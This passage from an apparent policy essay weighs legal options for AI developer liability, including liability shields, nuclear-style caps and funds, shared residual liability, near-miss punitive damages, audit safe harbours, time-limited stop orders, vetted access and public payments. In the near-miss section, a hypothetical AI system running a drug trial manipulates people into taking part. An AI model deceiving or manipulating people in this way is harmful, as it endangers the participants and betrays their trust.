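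The shield would benefit the public only if developers are withholding something useful because they fear lawsuits over disasters on this scale. In its published reasons, OpenAI doesn't name a model or feature that it had held back because of this fear, and developers have kept releasing frontier models in states that offer no shield. Existing law also limits their exposure. Judges sometimes find ways to restrict liability that they consider "enormous", as van der Merwe and colleagues note, and no developer can pay more than it owns. If a state adopted such a shield, it could test the benefit by checking whether developers restored uses they had blocked. If they restored nothing and spent less on safeguards, the public would have given up protection for no benefit.

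OpenAI changed its position in May. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," according to a report by the newsletter Transformer, reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards and had said nothing about the safe harbor. The Senate never voted on the bill. It went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after three extensions of the committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

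Both companies supported SB 315 instead, the Illinois law that requires yearly audits from 2028. The House passed it 110 to 0 (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The law gives victims no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties of up to $3 million. Secure AI, a non-profit group that campaigns for AI regulation, supported the audits. TechNet, which represents technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

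### Caps and shared funds

A less drastic option is to cap what a developer can owe and set up a fund to pay victims. The United States has done this for nuclear power since 1957 under the Price-Anderson Act. At first, power companies bought $60 million of private insurance for each reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

Today the industry covers both layers. A company must buy $500 million of insurance for each plant. If an accident costs more than that, every company with a large reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. In a serious accident, the companies give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

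The fund has never had to cover a disaster on that scale. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, roughly $190 billion at the time. That is almost 12 times the American fund's total.

A cap mainly reduces the fear of a ruinous judgment, and it makes the largest possible loss predictable enough to insure. But it leads the developer to make the same decision about both invented models. With a cap of $5 billion, the developer expects to pay $5 million for either model, so it releases both. With a cap of $20 billion, it expects to pay $20 million and withholds both. A cap also doesn't help a developer that owns less than the capped amount, because it already can't lose more than it owns.

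The nuclear fund would be hard to copy because it depends on many contributors. Eight AI developers paying $166 million each would raise about $1.3 billion. To raise $16 billion, each would have to pay $2 billion.

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who defends strict liability, rejects the nuclear industry's liability cap as a model for AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, the developer has to be liable for the largest losses too. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, which can make up for the weaker threat of lawsuits. In his view, nobody can yet write rules that would guarantee a safe frontier model.

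A liability cap may achieve less than objectors expect, because it won't help a technology that something else is holding back. American nuclear power companies had a cap throughout the 1980s and 1990s but ordered no new reactors, because plants had become expensive, demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and safety rules had tightened. A legislature that adopted a cap for AI would therefore want to know whether insurers had begun to offer cover up to that amount and whether developers had allowed uses they previously blocked.

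Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes the opposite approach. If a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from figures such as its computation and AI revenue. American insurers already do something similar when one of them fails and can't pay its customers.

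Suppose the $40 billion disaster occurs and the developer responsible has $5 billion. The other developers owe the remaining $35 billion, and one with a 40 per cent share owes $14 billion. If the risk of the disaster is one in a thousand, that developer's expected cost from its rival's model is $14 million, so it has good reason to spend a few million checking the model's safeguards. Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree on minimum practices and insure one another. Developers may also be better than officials at spotting a dangerous model.

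The developer that causes the disaster still loses only its own $5 billion, so any added caution has to come from pressure by its rivals. They may press for more caution than the public would want, since they gain if a competitor's product is late. Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law if necessary, but an agreement to test every model for another six months could also mean that no rival offers a substitute when one developer delays a release. The formula may also be a poor measure of risk. If it relies on computation and revenue, a careful large company could owe more than a careless small one.

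Loss sharing therefore responds more to underdeterrence than to the public-cost objection. It may still cost the public less than a licensing system, because no official has to approve a release. Friedman acknowledges that it would have little effect if courts rarely found the first developer liable. Loss sharing would be failing if companies paid into an insurance fund but never asked to see one another's test results.

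### Charging for near misses

Some losses would be too large for any company to pay, so Weil proposes charging for them earlier through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts now award these mainly to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but he would also use them when a small accident shows that the developer took a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The developer would compensate those people and also pay for the chance that a system that deceives people could have done something far worse.

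In AXRP's *28*, a podcast interview, Weil gives the example of a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people, and says that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a thousand times what an insurer would cover. At those odds, the expected loss from deploying the system is $1 billion, but no developer could pay the full $10 trillion if the deaths occurred.

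Suppose that 1,000 near misses occur for every such catastrophe. A court could then charge $10 billion for each near miss, an amount that insurance would cover. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe has about a one-in-ten chance of a near miss, so its developer would expect to pay $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. The developer would then take the risk as seriously as if it could pay the $10 trillion itself.

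If only ten near misses occur for every catastrophe, the chance of a near miss falls to one in 1,000. The court would have to charge $1 trillion per near miss to reach the same total, but the developer could pay only $10 billion. Its expected payment would be $10 million, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Requiring approval is the kind of rule that could delay useful models most.

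American law is also an obstacle. According to AXRP, courts require malice or recklessness before they consider punitive damages, and the Constitution limits the size of these damages relative to the victim's own loss. The Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of that loss will be acceptable. If a near miss caused $5 million in injuries, a $10 billion award would be 2,000 times the victims' loss. A legislature could drop the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

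Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil thinks their errors matter little as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. But the errors may not balance, since the judges Viscusi studied were harsher on unfamiliar risks than on familiar ones.

Near-miss damages have an advantage for the public over a licence, because a developer with no accidents pays nothing and doesn't have to wait for approval. But they increase deterrence for every dangerous model, including one with large external benefits. A developer that had to expect the full $40 million would withhold both invented models. The damages might also lead companies to hide small accidents. If reports of minor incidents fell sharply after the first large award while outside researchers kept finding as many problems as before,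 the rule would be suppressing the warnings it depends on.

### Safe harbours for developers that pass a check

A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions. Suppliers left the implant industry partly because they couldn't predict what a court would do, and a safe harbour is meant to reduce that uncertainty. The safe harbour in SB 3444 was very generous because developers largely chose the conditions themselves. A stricter version would require an independent organisation to examine the developer first.

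An early version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI systems and given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. A later version would have set up a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California law and another for going well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

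Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations", and developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the developer had an audit done to one of the act's standards, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Descriptions of the act as a safe harbour or liability shield are therefore out of date.

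Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from biology laboratories but expects lawsuits over biology to cost $60 million, so it blocks detailed biology answers. If a $5 million audit created a legal presumption that halved the expected liability to $30 million, the total cost would be $35 million, less than the laboratories bring in, and the developer would unblock the answers. If the audit were only one piece of evidence and reduced the expected liability to $50 million, the total would be $55 million, and the answers would stay blocked.

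A stronger safe harbour gives a developer that has passed the check less reason to take precautions the verifier didn't ask for. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that lawsuits can adapt to new dangers faster than written rules, and that many separate courts are harder to lobby than one agency. A presumption that victims can overturn with evidence of carelessness keeps some of these advantages, while complete immunity loses them.

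Verifiers may also be too lenient, because developers choose and pay them. California's act forbids payment that depends on the result, but developers may still stop hiring a verifier that fails too many models. The clearest evidence of leniency would be the share of models each verifier failed and how often the models it approved later caused harm. The act requires verifiers to report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't require them to include audit results, so the state could find it hard to tell whether the checks work.

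Another kind of safe harbour reduces duplicate work without limiting lawsuits. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois's SB 315 lets developers rely on a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard matches the state's duties on risk assessment and independent audits. This answers the complaint that companies must do the same work several times, and it gives up little protection as long as someone checks that the two standards match.

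### Shorter and narrower orders to stop

An order to stop a model does harm for as long as it lasts, so a time limit caps the harm. Suppose officials believe there is a one-in-twenty chance that a model is about to help someone kill 10,000 people. Stopping it prevents 500 expected deaths. If the model would save ten lives a day, a 14-day order is worthwhile because it loses only 140 lives, but a 60-day order loses 600, more than it is expected to save.

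American courts already limit emergency orders in this way. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side, but it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for another 14. A private party seeking one must usually deposit money to compensate the other side if the order proves wrong. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order is more than three times as long as the initial 14-day limit. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval before any halt.

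Time limits and court review reduce a developer's fear of losing a product indefinitely because of a mistake, but they also give up some protection. If the developer needs 30 days to repair the model and the order lapses after 14, the public faces the danger for 16 days unless a judge extends the order. A court hearing before an order takes effect may be too slow when an attack is already under way. One compromise is to let officials immediately impose an order that lasts a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

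An order's scope matters as much as its length. The order against Fable 5 affected every user because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest. A better provision would require officials to ask first whether the developer could block one dangerous ability or keep hospitals connected. If a government kept renewing its "temporary" orders, or if judges overturned most of them, that would be good evidence that the limits weren't working or that officials were acting on weak grounds. If officials issued no orders, that would be harder to interpret, because models might be safe or officials might think the procedure was too slow to bother with.

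### Access for people who need the dangerous abilities

Some losses arise because a filter can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a poisoner, but the developer may be able to by checking who they are. David Utzke, an AI and cybersecurity specialist, recommended this, telling CBS News that lawmakers should decide which abilities to offer the public and which to reserve for experts, much as the state licenses pilots.

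Vetted access changes the figures for the invented models. Suppose that most of the danger comes from one ability, and that restricting it to approved users cuts the expected harm from $40 million to $5 million. Suppose also that outsiders keep 90 per cent of their benefits and the checks cost $1 million. A developer liable for all the harm would then make $4 million from either model ($10 million minus $5 million and $1 million), so it would release both. Society would gain $94 million from the first and $22 million from the second, which was worth withholding without vetted access.

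Developers can already set up such programmes, and Anthropic has done so for security work and biology. A law could encourage more of them by stating that giving a vetted laboratory an unfiltered model doesn't count as carelessness if the developer followed a recognised checking procedure. This would reduce the kind of deterrence seen in the implant industry. Legislators could also fund the checks, so that a small hospital's security team gets access as early as a large bank's. In Commey's model, giving chosen defenders early access did best under the baseline assumptions.

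Vetting does not reliably stop an approved user from causing harm. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army laboratory scientist authorised to work with anthrax bacteria, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Someone who was never vetted can also gain access to an approved user's account. A developer can reduce these risks by recording what vetted users ask and giving each one only the abilities they need, though researchers may object to a company watching their unpublished work.

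Requiring approval harms people who never get it. A university biologist can show an employer and a laboratory address, but a gifted student or a scientist in a country with few official registers may not be able to. Slow approval is also a problem. If it takes six months to approve a laboratory and a new model appears every three, the laboratory will always be behind the latest model. Waiting times, refusal rates and the range of institutions admitted would show whether a programme was restoring lost research or only serving those who already had the most help.

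### Paying for benefits that developers can't charge for

None of the changes to liability can distinguish between the two hypothetical models, because they differ only in a benefit that the developer doesn't receive. A government could instead pay the developer for that benefit and leave it liable for the harm.

If the government pays the developer $100 million for the first model's external benefit, the developer's expected gain is $70 million ($10 million plus $100 million, minus $40 million). For the second model, the payment is $20 million and the developer expects to lose $10 million. It therefore releases the first and withholds the second, as society would want. The public remains protected because the developer still pays for any harm, but taxpayers fund the payments.

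England's health service has tried something similar with antibiotics. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to prevent bacteria from becoming resistant, so the drugs sell poorly even though everyone benefits from having them. Since 2022 the health service has paid a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however many patients take them. A government could likewise pay a developer to keep a biology model available to public laboratories, or pay for each drug candidate that passes an independent test.

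Weil recommends prizes and subsidies for AI safety research. If one company finds a way to stop models from deceiving people, every other developer can use it, and the inventor earns little from them. So even a company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would spend too little on such research. Prizes for better filters would also help address the objection, because a better filter blocks fewer harmless questions.

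Payment has two serious weaknesses. First, someone has to measure the benefit, and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. If officials put the second model's external benefit at $35 million instead of $20 million, the developer would expect a $5 million gain, release the model, and leave society $10 million worse off. Paying only after patients have benefited would reduce that error, but the developer would have to wait years for the money.

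The second weakness is that subsidies work well only if developers face a real threat of liability. A developer with $5 billion in assets expects to pay only $5 million for the $40 billion disaster. With a $20 million subsidy, it would expect to make $25 million from the second model, so the government would be paying for a release that does more harm than good. A subsidy must therefore be combined with compulsory insurance, shared liability or a safety requirement. Auditors could compare what the scheme paid for with what companies were already offering without payment. If the two were nearly the same, the money would be going to shareholders.

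### Which objections a better rule can answer

The options suit different versions of the objection.

| Version of the objection | Options that answer it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate paperwork slows useful work | Accept one government's standard in place of another's | The cost of the tests themselves |
| Fear of lawsuits makes developers block useful answers | A cap with a fund; a safe harbour after an independent check | Less reason to take extra precautions |
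| Patients wait longer for medicines | Vetted access for researchers; public payment | Discoveries by people who don't get access |
| Defenders lose a tool that attackers can replace | Early access for defenders; exemptions from stop orders | Approved users who misuse the model or lose control of it |
| Officials stop a safe model by mistake | Time limits; court review; narrower orders | Benefits lost until the order ends |
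| Open models disappear | Prizes for safeguards that survive copying and changes | No way to recall released weights |
| Foreign rivals take the lead | Cheaper duties at home | Rivals that the law doesn't reach |
| Delay postpones an end to most disease | Vetted access and payment, if the delay is short | Very large losses from any delay that is left |

Redrafting a rule cannot satisfy someone who holds Andreessen's view that any slowing of AI is wrong, however much harm it prevents. They would object to a two-day delay as well as a two-year one, and would accept only repeal. A better rule can reduce the number of deaths they attribute to it, but they would still object to the rest.

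A drafter can also do little about the objection concerning foreign rivals. A state can keep compliance costs low, but it can't make a Chinese developer follow its rule or control how large a lead an American company has. The strength of this objection depends on foreign policy and on facts about the rival.

For open models, the difficulty is technical. Once the weights are public, a developer can't check who uses them, limit an order to one ability or restore a safeguard that someone has removed. If the same ability helps both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker, and nobody has found a safeguard that still works after the model is copied, legislators have to choose between letting everyone have the ability and making some people wait for it.

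The version of the objection about ending most disease depends on a forecast. If the forecast is right, a rule that delayed the technology by even one day could lead to tens of thousands of deaths. But a rule that prevented a permanent disaster could be worth years of delay. Changing a rule's wording can shorten the delay, but it can't establish which forecast is true.
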